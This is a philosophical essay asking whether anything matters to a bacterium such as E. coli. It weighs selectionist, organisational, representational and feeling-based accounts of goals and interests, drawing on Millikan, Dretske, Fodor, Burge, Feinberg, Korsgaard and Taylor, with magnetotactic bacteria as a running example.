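In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, the Swampman, walks away and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson asked whether the Swampman's words and thoughts would mean anything. Millikan considers a similar double, formed when scattered molecules happen to come together, and asks whether its heart would have the purpose of pumping blood.

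She answers that it would not. The double's heart is not a copy of earlier hearts, and nothing with a function produced it. The heart also could not be defective, because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

The same applies to a double of *E. coli*. It would have working receptors, swim up a gradient of galactose, feed and divide, but on Millikan's view none of its parts would be for anything. The view that goals are patterns in behaviour gives the opposite result, and so does the organisational account, because the cell would depend on its own activity from the first moment. Millikan's result looks odder still when the double divides. The daughters' receptors would be copies of receptors that had helped to feed the parent, so by her rough definition they would have a function, although they might be chemically identical to the parent's. Some selectionists also require a trait to have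 beaten some alternative, and on their view the receptors would have no function until a later generation.

Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even though they know what the word means. Her definition is meant to identify what underlies the cases we recognise as functions, as H₂O underlies the familiar properties of water, and not to describe what people have in mind when they talk about functions. William Harvey discovered what the heart does long before Darwin, just as people knew water before they knew its chemistry. She thinks imaginary counterexamples cannot refute such a definition. In the real world, nothing as complex as an organism has ever turned up without the right history. Complex, well-adjusted behaviour is therefore a reliable sign of purpose without being what purpose consists in, just as turning litmus paper red is only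 a sign of acidity.

This is a reasonable defence of a scientific term, but a much less convincing account of mattering. Suppose the accidental double is a dog, and someone is starving it. It would be hard to believe that hunger is bad for an ordinary dog but not for this one, merely because this one has no ancestors. Selectionists can avoid that conclusion by saying that history determines what the dog's stomach is for, while something about the dog in the present determines whether hunger is bad for it. But they then need another theory to explain mattering.

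### Whether benefit comes before selection

Defenders of the organisational account can also argue that selectionists have the order wrong. In the first cell where a mutation produced a working galactose receptor, the receptor led the cell to food, and the gene spread because of this. Selection preserved a benefit that already existed, so the benefit cannot depend on selection. On this argument, the receptor had a function in that first cell because it helped to maintain the organisation that maintained it.

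A selectionist can accept that the first receptor was useful but deny that it was *for* anything. Noses hold up glasses but are not for that, and a theory of function ought to separate functions from lucky effects. The organisational account can also make this distinction, since glasses do not help maintain the nose. The two accounts then disagree about whether a useful mutation is a lucky effect the first time it works. Both can agree that the cell already benefited, which is enough for the question of mattering.

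The argument works less well for traits that never benefited their bearers. The frenzy of *Antechinus* did not spread because it maintained the males. Saying that it served the lineage brings the organisational account closer to the historical theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez raise this objection to Moreno and his colleagues. Parents pass on things, such as the contents of an egg, that help the offspring but do nothing to maintain the parent. The organisational account can give these things functions only by treating several generations as one self-maintaining system. A trait then has its function because earlier instances had effects that led to its existence, as the historical theories already held.

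### Whether goals explain anything

The dispute between selectionists and biologists who speak of agency sharpened in 2025, when DiFrisco and Gawne published a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They mainly criticised a 2022 article in which the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that the agency of organisms fills gaps left by explanations that focus on genes. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that goal-directed behaviour is something biologists have to explain and doesn't itself explain anything in biology. They say biologists already explain it by combining natural selection with feedback mechanisms.

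Defenders of this view challenge believers in agency to name a goal, outside human psychology, that differs from what selection would lead us to expect. Pointing to mistakes doesn't meet the challenge. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently taking the shiny surface for water, but past selection for finding water explains this. Showing that a system reliably reaches some state isn't enough either. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. This is a serious problem for using persistence and plasticity as criteria for having a goal.

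DiFrisco and Gawne's objection about testing is that an experimenter cannot vary a goal by itself. A biologist studying why a wound heals can block a signalling molecule and see what happens, but she cannot remove the goal of healing and leave the rest of the tissue as it was. The goal also gives her no way to predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour. They object for the same reason to the claim that the organism as a whole controls its parts, since nobody can disturb the whole without disturbing some part of it.

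DiFrisco and Gawne largely exempt the organisational account. They read it as defining agency by cellular processes that biologists can explain without mentioning agency, so they think the word is unnecessary there. Egbert's models are a useful test of this view because they predict how starved and overfed cells will move. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that the prediction comes from the proposed mechanism and would be the same if nobody called the cell an agent. That seems correct, but it is an objection to the word "agent" and leaves open whether the cell's metabolism gives it norms.

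The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses them of a category error because they treat agency, which is a phenomenon, as a rival theory. One could describe photosynthesis entirely as molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis is an empty concept. Ball agrees that selection gave organisms their goals. But we can know that foxes evolved to chase hares without knowing when a particular fox will give up, and we can know that hunger is adaptive without knowing how it works. He also concedes that some writers on agency have claimed too much.

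Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation leaves questions about mechanisms open, although DiFrisco and Gawne want biologists to study those mechanisms as well. His comparison of agency with photosynthesis is weaker, because chemists can test for photosynthesis by measuring what a leaf takes in and gives off, but there is no agreed measurement for agency. His own description of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, shows the danger of lacking one. He says it pursues its prey much as a fox pursues a hare, but phages cannot propel themselves and reach bacteria by drifting into them.

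The exchange continued in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), where Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her, that agency in her sense results from physical processes and involves no conscious desire, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. DiFrisco answers that talk of an organism's decisions is only "a convenient and compact way" to refer to a mechanism. Henry Potter, who defends the concept of agency, thinks the best way forward is to develop indicators that measure its different dimensions, though according to the essay no proper theory of this kind exists yet. *A Matter of Time* attempts one, citing the charge of untestability and offering a provisional list of signs to look for, including whether a system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen.

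Bourrat and Barron take a more modest position, separating whether a system could have a goal from whether it helps to explain the system as if it had one. Explanations in terms of goals can be short and suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they can leave out details that turn out to be important. Levin and Resnik make a stronger claim for such explanations. They accept that selection alone explains many adaptations, but say that existing approaches cannot adequately explain or extend their experiments on how bodies grow and regenerate. To meet DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge, they would have to show that thinking about goals led to a result that an account of the feedback between cells would not have suggested.

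DiFrisco and Gawne allow one kind of goal that selection does not set. People can invent a game whose aim has nothing to do with survival or reproduction, and they can tell an investigator what they are trying to do. DiFrisco and Gawne think such goals require a mental representation of the outcome, which they believe only some animals with complex nervous systems can form.

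## The view that goals require representation

If DiFrisco and Gawne are right that goals of this kind require a mental representation of the outcome, *E. coli* has no such goals. Philosophers of mind defended similar requirements in the 1980s, and two of them used single-celled organisms as test cases.

The argument that goals require representation starts from the fact that a goal usually doesn't exist yet. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants a glass of water, but she doesn't have the water yet, and a future event cannot cause a present one. Something in her must therefore represent that event now. Her desire can do this because it is a present state about a future outcome. Without such a state, each of her movements might cause the next, but nothing would make the last one the goal of the series rather than just its end.

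Representation also explains how someone can pursue what doesn't exist. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone. There was no stone, so they cannot have been related to it as a cell is related to a drop of sugar. They could look for it because they had an idea of it. Finally, representation can settle which goal a system has when its behaviour fits several. *E. coli* swims towards galactose, but we could equally describe its goal as food, or as whatever binds to its receptors. With a person, we would ask which of these she had in mind.

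Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained the torpedo's behavior by its present error, without appealing to causes in the future. Someone who thinks goals require representation can accept this and add that a signal measuring how far the torpedo is off target already represents the target. *E. coli* has no such signal. Its runs just last longer when the concentration rises. On this view, the cell reacts repeatedly but doesn't pursue anything.

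### Fodor's paramecium

Anyone who holds that goals require representation has to say which systems have representations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head, faced a well-known objection, according to which, if we explain what people do by their representations, we need a reason not to do the same for a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. If we do it for a paramecium, we then need a reason not to do it for a paper clip. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes Fodor's answer in his 1986 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*.

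Fodor's answer depends on a distinction between two sorts of property. A nomic property is one that figures in laws of nature, such as the brightness of a light or the concentration of a chemical. Being a crumpled shirt is not a nomic property. Shirts can be silk or cotton, and can crumple in any number of ways, and no law of physics or chemistry mentions them. Yet a person can pick the crumpled shirts out of a pile and iron them. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

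1. A system can respond to a nomic property through a mechanism that links the property to the response by law.
2. No mechanism can link a person to crumpled shirts in this direct way, because there are no laws about crumpled shirts.
3. She must therefore detect properties that do fall under laws, such as patterns of light, and use them to represent the object as a crumpled shirt. That representation then guides what she does.
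4. A paramecium responds only to nomic properties, so we have no reason to credit it with representations.

*E. coli* seems to fit the argument well. It also climbs gradients of MeAsp, which it cannot use, so it seems to respond to the chemical property of binding to a receptor rather than the property of being food.

Silvers calls Fodor's arguments provocative but thinks counterexamples leave them inconclusive. One difficulty is that the test is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Suppose a dog always fetches crumpled shirts. It may be responding to them as crumpled shirts, or to a complicated mixture of smells and edges that the shirts in the house happen to share. To decide between these, we would need to know whether the dog represents shirts, which is what we were using the test to find out.

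Egbert's simulated cells raise another difficulty. They gathered around whatever their metabolism could use, and such substances need not have much else in common. In this respect, being food is rather like being a crumpled shirt. Fodor could reply that the cells respond only to the amount of catalyst inside them, which affects their tumbling by law. But a person's muscles also respond by law to her nerves, so the same reasoning would seem to show that she isn't responding to shirts.

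### Whether the meaning does any work

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, set a different requirement in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Many states carry information about other things, as tree rings do about a tree's age, but Dretske thought a system acts for a reason only if the meaning of its internal state helps explain what it does. He contrasted this with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken just the same if they had meant something else, or nothing.

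Dretske thought that learning gives meaning a role in explaining behavior. Suppose a puppy learns that the rattle of a certain drawer means food. A brain state that occurs when the drawer rattles comes to make the puppy run to the kitchen, because that state has regularly been followed by food. If it had been followed by baths instead, the same state would now make the puppy hide under the sofa. The fact that the state indicates food therefore helps explain why the puppy runs to the kitchen.

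In *E. coli*, CheA's activity controls the motors because of inherited genes, not because of anything the cell encounters in its lifetime. Natural selection may have favoured this wiring because, in the cell's ancestors, CheA's activity correlated with the presence of food. Dretske replied that selection explains why there are many organisms with this wiring, but not why any one of them behaves as it does. Someone who follows Millikan and treats ancestry as part of what an organism is will find this reply less convincing.

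Fred Adams, who draws on Dretske's work, has used a similar requirement to argue against bacterial cognition. *The Mark of the Cognitive*, by Adams and Garrison, ties cognition to actions that we explain by the agent's reasons. On their view, a cognitive system acts to achieve a goal, and it represents both the goal and the strategy for reaching it. According to Elpidorou's *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison exclude bacteria because chemistry completely explains how the cells sense and move, and nothing in that chemistry amounts to a reason. They accept that human beings also consist of chemicals, but claim that some of the chemical states in a human being represent something. They also exclude a slime mould that finds the shortest way through a maze and Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans.

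In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims reconstructs another argument, which Adams added in 2018. When a woman feels a room getting warmer, she also senses an increase in the average energy of the air's molecules, because the two go together. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Her sensing carries information about both, while her thought is about only one and can be true or false. Adams holds that cognition begins with this kind of thought, and that plants and bacteria never have it. In *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin reports that Adams has likened plants to garage doors.

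Elpidorou objects that this reasoning is circular. To show that every cognitive system acts for reasons, Adams and Garrison point to bacteria and slime moulds, which do not act for reasons and which they take to be non-cognitive. But someone who doubts their criterion will also doubt that bacteria are non-cognitive. Adams and Garrison could treat it as common sense that bacteria are non-cognitive, but their opponents don't share that assumption.

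He also describes a patient, DF, whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide. DF could not say at what angle a slot was set, or show the angle by turning another slot to match, but she could easily post a card through it when researchers asked her to. Elpidorou takes this to be cognitive behaviour that her beliefs and desires do not explain. Sims makes a similar point about a baseball fielder, who can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without having to work out where it will land.

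These examples are evidence against requiring a system to represent its strategy. They are weaker evidence against requiring it to represent its goal, because DF knew she was supposed to post the card and the fielder wants to catch the ball. Both people already have a goal and reach it with less internal guidance than one might expect, whereas *E. coli* may not have a goal.

Adams mainly objects to the use of the word "cognition". Fulda agrees that bacteria do not think, but regards them as agents with goals. Adams's criticism applies to Fulda's view only if a system must be able to think to do one thing in order to achieve another, and Fulda denies this.

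### What the magnet stands for

Anyone who grants that a bacterium has representations still has to say what they represent. Dretske discussed this problem in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, using the example of bacteria that contain magnets.

In 1975 the biologist Richard Blakemore traced the magnetic sensitivity of these bacteria to chains of tiny magnetic crystals called magnetosomes. *Escape motility of multicellular magnetotactic prokaryotes* reports that he saw the cells as "swimming compass needles". The Earth's magnetic field turns the cell, and the cell swims along the field line. According to *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria*, the field slopes downwards towards the north in the Northern Hemisphere and upwards in the Southern. Cells from the north mostly swim north and cells from the south mostly swim south, so both go down. Biologists think this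 is useful because the bacteria live at or just below the level where oxygen runs out, and the water nearer the surface contains too much oxygen for them.

If, as Dretske supposed, the magnet alone guides a northern cell and represents something, the cell's behaviour fits at least three interpretations of what the magnet represents. These interpretations differ only in when the cell counts as mistaken.

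| Where the cell is | "The field here points that way" | "Magnetic north is that way" | "There is less oxygen that way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its home pond | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moved to the Southern Hemisphere, where it swims up | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Beside a bar magnet that turns it south and up | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Neither the cell's behavior nor the information its magnet carries can show which column is right. The cell does the same thing in every case, and in its home pond the magnet's direction correlates with the field, with north and with low oxygen.

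Some philosophers try to settle the matter by deriving content from functions selected in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on such theories, what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. For Millikan, content depends on what the user of the representation needs, and here the user is the machinery that propels the cell. When that machinery helped the cell's ancestors survive, it did so by taking them to water with less oxygen. Going north as such did them no good. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she concludes that magnetosomes direct the cell away from oxygen, not towards north. A northern cell in the Southern Hemisphere therefore misrepresents where the oxygen is.

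Dretske was less confident, because the magnet's function can be described in two ways. It could be to show where there is less oxygen, or to show the direction of the local field, which in normal conditions is enough to get the cell to the right place. On the second description, the magnet still does its job when a bar magnet leads the cell to its death. Dretske concluded that a system this simple does not clearly misrepresent anything. He thought that definite mistakes require an organism that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it. Its various signals then have the thing itself in common, rather than any single stimulus.

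According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that functions are not definite enough to give representations a definite content. Fodor emphasized this objection. In *Against Darwinism*, he discusses frogs that snap at flies and doubts that an account of selection can establish what the snapping is for. If nearly every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond was a fly, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark moving things did equally well. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that neither informational nor selectionist theories pick out contents as fine-grained as those we usually assume our mental states have.

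Millikan has a good answer to whether the magnet represents north or a lack of oxygen, because only the lack of oxygen explains why the ancestors survived. Her answer works less well for closer alternatives, such as "less oxygen that way", "safety that way" and "good growing conditions that way", because the ancestors' survival fits each of them.

Later research complicates the example by showing that the magnet does not steer the cell by itself. *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment* explains that the magnetic field passively aligns the cell, while the rotation of its flagella determines which way it swims along the field line. That rotation depends mainly on oxygen and other chemical conditions. The magnet therefore reduces a search in three dimensions to a search along a line.

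*Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes two ways of searching that line. Some bacteria track whether oxygen is rising or falling and turn around when it changes the wrong way. When experimenters reversed the magnetic field, these cells stayed in the same layer. Their magnets cannot mean "less oxygen that way", because they do not indicate one direction rather than the other. Other bacteria swim one way relative to the field when oxygen is above an upper threshold, and keep going until it falls below a lower one. In these cells, the magnet and the oxygen signal together are the best candidate for a state that means "less oxygen that way".

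Some bacteria in a Massachusetts salt pond also swim south in high oxygen, although they live in the Northern Hemisphere. The usual explanation based on selection doesn't account for them. It has some support elsewhere, judging by the title of *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* (2026).

Millikan later regarded the magnetosome as a representation that both describes the world and directs action, so that "less oxygen that way" and "go that way" are a single message. If she is right, the magnetic bacterium meets the requirement that a goal be represented. The requirement rules out goals in bacteria only when combined with a more demanding theory of representation, such as Dretske's or Adams's.

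### Burge's agents without representations

The philosopher Tyler Burge has a more demanding theory of representation but doesn't use it to deny that single cells act. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that selectionists confuse being useful with being accurate. An animal that bolts at every shadow may live longer than one that waits to make sure. Even when there is no predator, its false alarm does what selection favoured it for. Burge concludes that having a function does not by itself make a state accurate or inaccurate.

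Burge thinks representation begins with perceptual constancies. Zed Adams and Maher explain these in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* with the example of a square table. (Zed Adams is not the Fred Adams who criticises bacterial cognition.) As someone walks round the table, the image on her retina keeps changing, and a table of another shape could have produced any one of those images. Yet she sees a single table of constant shape, because her visual system automatically favours likely causes of the image over unlikely ones, such as a table that keeps changing shape. Burge says her perception is accurate or inaccurate because it singles out something beyond the stimulation of her eyes.

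Methylation in *E. coli* looks a little like a constancy, since it lets the cell respond similarly to a given proportional rise in attractant at very different background levels. Burge would presumably answer that methylation only adjusts the receptors to current stimulation, and that the cell does not single out any object as the source. Zed Adams and Maher doubt that such differences can separate representation from simple sensory response. Constancy mechanisms, like simple sensory responses, are automatic and follow regular laws. Adams and Maher argue that if a simple sensory response is not a representation, the added complexity of a constancy mechanism is not enough to make one.

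Burge holds that a paramecium can act even though it lacks representations. He thinks that theories which require beliefs or intentions for action "hyper-intellectualize" agency, and he recognises a primitive agency that evolved earlier and extends to paramecia and amoebae. When a paramecium swims by beating its hairs in a coordinated way, the whole organism is acting, whereas a chemical change in one part of it is not an action. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, summarises the criterion for action as functional behaviour of the whole organism that issues from its "central behavioral capacities".

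Pollon objects that nobody could test Burge's criterion. If "central" means a central nervous system, paramecia are not agents, although Burge wants to count them as agents. If it means something looser, almost anything that moves might qualify. Pollon argues that the criterion fits every theory of action, including the ones Burge rejects, and is therefore trivial.

*E. coli* supports him. One could say that a run comes from a central capacity, because a cluster of receptors signals to all the motors through a shared supply of CheY. One could also say that each motor merely responds to the CheY around it. Biologists agree about the receptors, the CheY and the motors, and no further measurement would show which description meets Burge's criterion.

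Pollon defines a basic agent as something that moves itself towards the best overall place for its competing needs, a criterion he thinks observation could refute. He applies it to the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*, which both use several kinds of sensory input to settle on a position that trades one need off against another. The definition leaves open whether these organisms represent anything. Egbert's simulated cells did something similar with their two nutrients.

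### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Burge and deny that most animal life involves representation. Philosophers call the property of being directed at or about something "intentionality", and have generally assumed that whatever has it represents something. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, describes how Hutto and Myin reject this assumption. They say that a state has content only if there are conditions under which it is correct, and that such content appears only with language and shared symbols. In their view, simpler creatures are directed at things through the attitude that the whole organism shows in its behaviour. Hutto and Myin extend this account to perception, action and some forms of memory and imagination.

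Thompson and Di Paolo's enactive view holds that sugar is significant for a cell because of the cell's metabolism. Its defenders can argue that this significance must come before representation. A state could hardly represent sugar as food unless sugar were already food for the cell, and it is food whether or not anything represents it. This seems right, but someone who thinks goals require representation can accept it, because it concerns what is good for the cell and not what the cell is pursuing.

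Schlicht agrees with Hutto and Myin that directedness doesn't require content, but doubts that their wider programme is useful for cognitive science. He proposes that whole organisms are directed at things, while states and mechanisms inside them represent. An organism can therefore be directed at sugar even if nothing inside it represents sugar. If it does have mechanisms that represent, it can be directed at more things, including things that don't exist.

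Sims says that simple organisms do represent, in an undemanding way. He attributes to them a "weak intentionality", which consists of internal processes that prepare the whole organism for what is coming. Some yeasts, for example, get ready to digest galactose before their glucose runs out. Such a process both describes the surroundings and directs the organism's response, much like the magnetosome on Millikan's reading. It doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually keeps the organism alive. Hutto and Myin would ask why anyone should call this content if accuracy matters so little.

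### When the goal is absent

The opponents often defend different claims. One claim is that a system must represent a goal for the goal to guide its behaviour at all, and another is that it must represent the goal when nothing in its present surroundings leads there.

The argument about the glass of water doesn't establish the stronger claim, because the present thing that stands in for a future outcome can be outside the system. For *E. coli*, it can be the gradient, which reaches the cell before the cell is at the peak and leads it there. But if a dog returns a week later to dig up a bone and no smell of the bone reaches it, something in the dog has to make up for the missing signal, and "representation" seems a fair name for that.

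Schlicht accepts only a weaker claim. He says that creatures that represent nothing can be directed at things that exist, but that being directed at things that don't exist requires the right kind of neural and cognitive machinery. Djedovic similarly distinguishes simple agents, which respond to what their circumstances offer, from cognitive agents, which can take the world to be a certain way, rightly or wrongly, and act on that.

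Brown and Berg's experiment, in which cells made longer runs although there was no peak to find, shows that this line is hard to apply. If the cells were directed at a peak, they were directed at something that did not exist, and by Schlicht's standard they must have represented it. One can avoid this conclusion by saying that they were directed only at a rise in concentration, which was real. But then the cell's goal in an ordinary gradient is also a rise in concentration, not sugar. Similarly, a magnetic bacterium in the wrong hemisphere has made a mistake if it is looking for less oxygen, but not if it is following the field. If it has made a mistake, a defender of contentless directedness has to explain the mistake without saying that anything in the cell is false.

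Barandiaran and Egbert's calculation offers such an explanation because it judges a movement by how it affects survival, not by what any internal state means. By this measure, the magnetic bacterium can make a wrong movement without being wrong about where it is. The calculation assumes that the cell's survival sets a norm for it, and an account of goals without representation has to rely more heavily on that assumption.

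The weaker claim is more plausible. It allows *E. coli* to pursue sugar along a gradient but denies that the cell could look for sugar it has no sign of. Experiments would have to determine how much a single cell can store about things that are no longer there. The methyl tags do preserve a trace of something absent, the concentration a few seconds ago, but that trace doesn't concern where the cell is going.

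Neither claim makes representation sufficient for mattering, and representing an absent goal is no more sufficient than the movement of the sugar meter's needle was. A car's satellite navigation system can give directions to a destination hundreds of miles away without receiving any signal from it, but storing the address does not make arriving matter to the device.

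## The view that nothing matters without feeling or a nervous system

Arriving does not matter to a car's navigation system. The obvious explanation is that the device feels nothing, and many philosophers accept it. They agree that oil is good for an engine and water is good for a plant, but they deny that either matters to the thing it benefits, because engines and plants have no point of view from which they could fare well or badly. The same may be true of *E. coli*. Sugar keeps the cell alive, but on this view, if the cell feels nothing, starving does not matter to it.

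### Feinberg's argument from desire

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that a being must have interests to have rights. People can repair the Taj Mahal, but this doesn't benefit the building, because it has no welfare of its own. If someone leaves money for a dog's care, however, the trustee has to look after the dog's interests and not just maintain it like a building.

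Trees are a harder case, because they grow according to their own nature, but Feinberg argued that they have no interests either. He thought that interests consist of desires and aims, and that these require something like belief. A dog that wants to get into the kitchen for food must expect, in some rudimentary way, that going in will lead to food. He also considered a creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue a certain quality, with no beliefs about it, and denied that it would desire that quality. *E. coli* fits this description well, so by Feinberg's standard it has a propensity but no desire, and therefore no interests.

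Feinberg thought that trees need water only in the sense that a car needs oil, which is that it can't run without it. A child needs a meal in a different sense, because going hungry harms the child. Feinberg did not think that plants' flourishing showed otherwise. When a gardener pinches off a bush's dead flowers to make it bloom more, we say that the bush is flourishing, although she is preventing it from making seeds. He concluded that our interest in the bush is what thrives in such cases.

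This is a fair point about garden shrubs, but Feinberg also claimed that human interests assign plants their functions, which is hard to believe of a forest nobody has seen. He admitted in a note that people also speak of weeds as flourishing, but attributed this to irony or metaphor. The organisational account offers a simpler explanation, which is that a weed's roots help to maintain the weed whether or not it serves human interests.

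Feinberg's description of mere things causes him another problem. He said that they have no "conative life", or life of striving, and he listed what such a life can include, from conscious wishes to direction of growth. Plants have a direction of growth, and he conceded that trees are not mere things, so only his requirement of something like belief excludes them.

Requiring belief is different from requiring feeling. Feinberg allowed that a brute longing, without any belief about what would satisfy it, might be a primitive form of consciousness, but he did not count it as a desire. His argument implies that a simple animal in pain has no interest in relief if it has no beliefs about what would stop the pain. Anyone who finds this implausible has a reason to make feeling, rather than belief, the condition for having interests.

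### Functioning well and having a good

Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, gives feeling this role in her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*. She describes value as "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone, and whatever is important must be important to someone (Korsgaard 2022, *Précis of fellow creatures*).

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which something can be good for a thing. In the functional sense, a whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife sharp, and a sharp knife does its job well. This is true even though the knife has no point of view. The other sense is that of a final good, which is worth having for its own sake and which only a creature with a point of view can have.

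Following Aristotle, Korsgaard treats an organism's function as keeping itself and its kind in existence. Rain is therefore functionally good for a plant, and the plant, unlike a knife, looks after its own functioning. An animal does this by perceiving the world and finding things attractive or repellent, depending on whether they are good or bad for it. Food is therefore not only functionally good for the animal but also something the animal seeks. Korsgaard concludes that final goods came into the world with animals. She defines "animal" by this way of living and admits that sponges, which zoologists count as animals, do not fit the definition very well.

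On this theory, function determines what is good for a creature, and feeling makes it the creature's own concern. Korsgaard regards pleasure as a perception of the good, not as the good itself, and people who crave salt and fat show that this perception can be wrong. Her disagreement with the organisational account is therefore narrower than it looks, since both sides can say that sugar helps *E. coli* to maintain itself. But Korsgaard's theory also requires that sugar strike the cell as attractive, and neither longer runs nor valence in Lyon's functional sense shows that it does.

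Korsgaard describes a fish that keeps biting at a piece of tinsel. She thinks it hardly matters whether we say the fish is trying to eat or just snapping at something bright, because from its "murky point of view" there is probably little difference. If a cleverer fish gives up once it finds the tinsel inedible, it was trying to eat. *E. coli* climbing a gradient of useless MeAsp behaves like the first fish. But the comparison helps only if the cell has at least a murky point of view.

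Korsgaard's account of function is less secure. She considers the objection that science no longer recognises natural purposes, and that organisms can hardly have the function of maintaining themselves if most of them age and die. She replies that functions exist from a point of view. A thirsty animal seeks water and does not seek old age, so water is part of its good and ageing is not. In the *Précis*, she says this point of view arose as the conscious self evolved. That makes it unclear in what sense rain was good for plants before any conscious creature existed.

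In a review of the book, Sebo (2019) says that an external standard sets a functional good and an internal standard sets a final good. A knife's functional good does depend on an external standard, since its users decide what it is for. But defenders of the organisational account argue that the standard for a bacterium comes from the cell's own activity, whether or not the cell is aware of it.

Korsgaard's animals have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but someone could hold that things can matter to any conscious being. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He argues that it would be wrong to kill one. It also seems natural to say that a Vulcan scientist's research matters to her. If so, a conscious being does not have to feel pleasure or pain for things to matter to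 it. But this does not support the claim that things matter to *E. coli* unless the cell is conscious in some other way.

### Taylor's centres of life

The American philosopher Paul Taylor denied that something must be conscious to have a good of its own. Peped's *Extract 1* (2011) summarises his view that every animal, plant and micro-organism is a "teleological-center-of-life", with a well-being that can improve or suffer. According to the course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he thought that organisms have a point of view in a non-subjective sense. We can take a tree's point of view by asking what helps or hinders its life. Someone who knows how a tree grows can see that a drought is bad for it, even if she wants the tree gone.

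Taylor also held that all organisms have equal worth. Gene Spitler objected that killing wildflowers would then be as wrong as killing people, and Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). One can reject equal worth and still accept that a wildflower has a good of its own. Spitler also called it a factual error to say that organisms pursue their own good. He is right that what an organism pursues may not benefit it, as with the male *Antechinus*, which mates so intensely that it dies. But an organism can have a good that it sometimes fails to pursue.

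The course notes *Paul Taylor* raise the objection that Taylor's view would also give machines a good of their own, since a car needs oil and a heat-seeking missile has a goal. A common reply is that the car's need belongs to its owner. This reply puts too much weight on where a need came from. Breeders developed broiler chickens to put on meat quickly for people's benefit, but a hungry chicken's need for food is still its own. It would also be strange if a wild cabbage had a good of its own and a garden cabbage did not.

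Taylor's defenders would do better to say that a cabbage, unlike a car, maintains itself, which would give their view the same foundation as the organisational account. Someone who thinks that mattering requires feeling will answer that the chicken differs from both the cabbage and the car, and that this is why we find its hunger much easier to take seriously.

### Whether feeling needs neurons

Anyone who concludes that nothing matters to *E. coli* must show both that mattering requires feeling and that the cell does not feel. The usual reason for thinking it does not feel is that it has no nervous system. Korsgaard's definition of an animal does not mention neurons. A reader's comment on *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard* quotes a passage from *Fellow Creatures* about an imaginary machine with conscious, valenced experiences that guide it towards its own functional good. The passage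 describes the machine's experiences but not what it is made of.

The evidence that links feeling to neurons comes mainly from creatures that have neurons, such as people whose feelings change after taking drugs or injuring their brains. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, argues that such evidence does not prove that brains produce experience. He borrows an analogy from William James, in which breaking a prism makes colours disappear even though the prism only revealed them and did not create them. Masi wants to keep open the possibility that mind is more fundamental than matter. The analogy shows at most that this is possible, and gives no reason to think that bacteria feel.

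His discussion of the cerebellum is more useful. This region contains most of the brain's neurons, but damage to it mainly affects movement and balance, and people born without one can get by with mild or moderate difficulties. So a large number of active neurons is apparently not enough for feeling, though it could still be necessary. Nobody can check by asking a creature without neurons what it feels, so any argument that neurons are necessary has to be based on what they do.

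### What a nervous system adds

*E. coli* is small enough to do without nerves, because the protein CheY diffuses from its receptors to its motors in a fraction of a second. Diffusion is slow over long distances because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. If a protein takes a tenth of a second to cross 2 micrometres, it will take nearly four months to cross 2 centimetres. An animal of that size needs a faster way to coordinate its parts.

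In 2013, Fred Keijzer, Marc van Duijn and Pamela Lyon proposed that the earliest nervous systems mainly coordinated sheets of contracting tissue, whereas people usually think of a nervous system as a link between senses and muscles. Cells that contract at random pull against each other and the animal goes nowhere, but if they pass signals to one another, a wave of contraction can move the whole body. This is a good reason to think that a large moving animal needs nerves or something similar. But a bacterium already acts as a unit, so it does not lack the coordination that these early nervous systems supplied.

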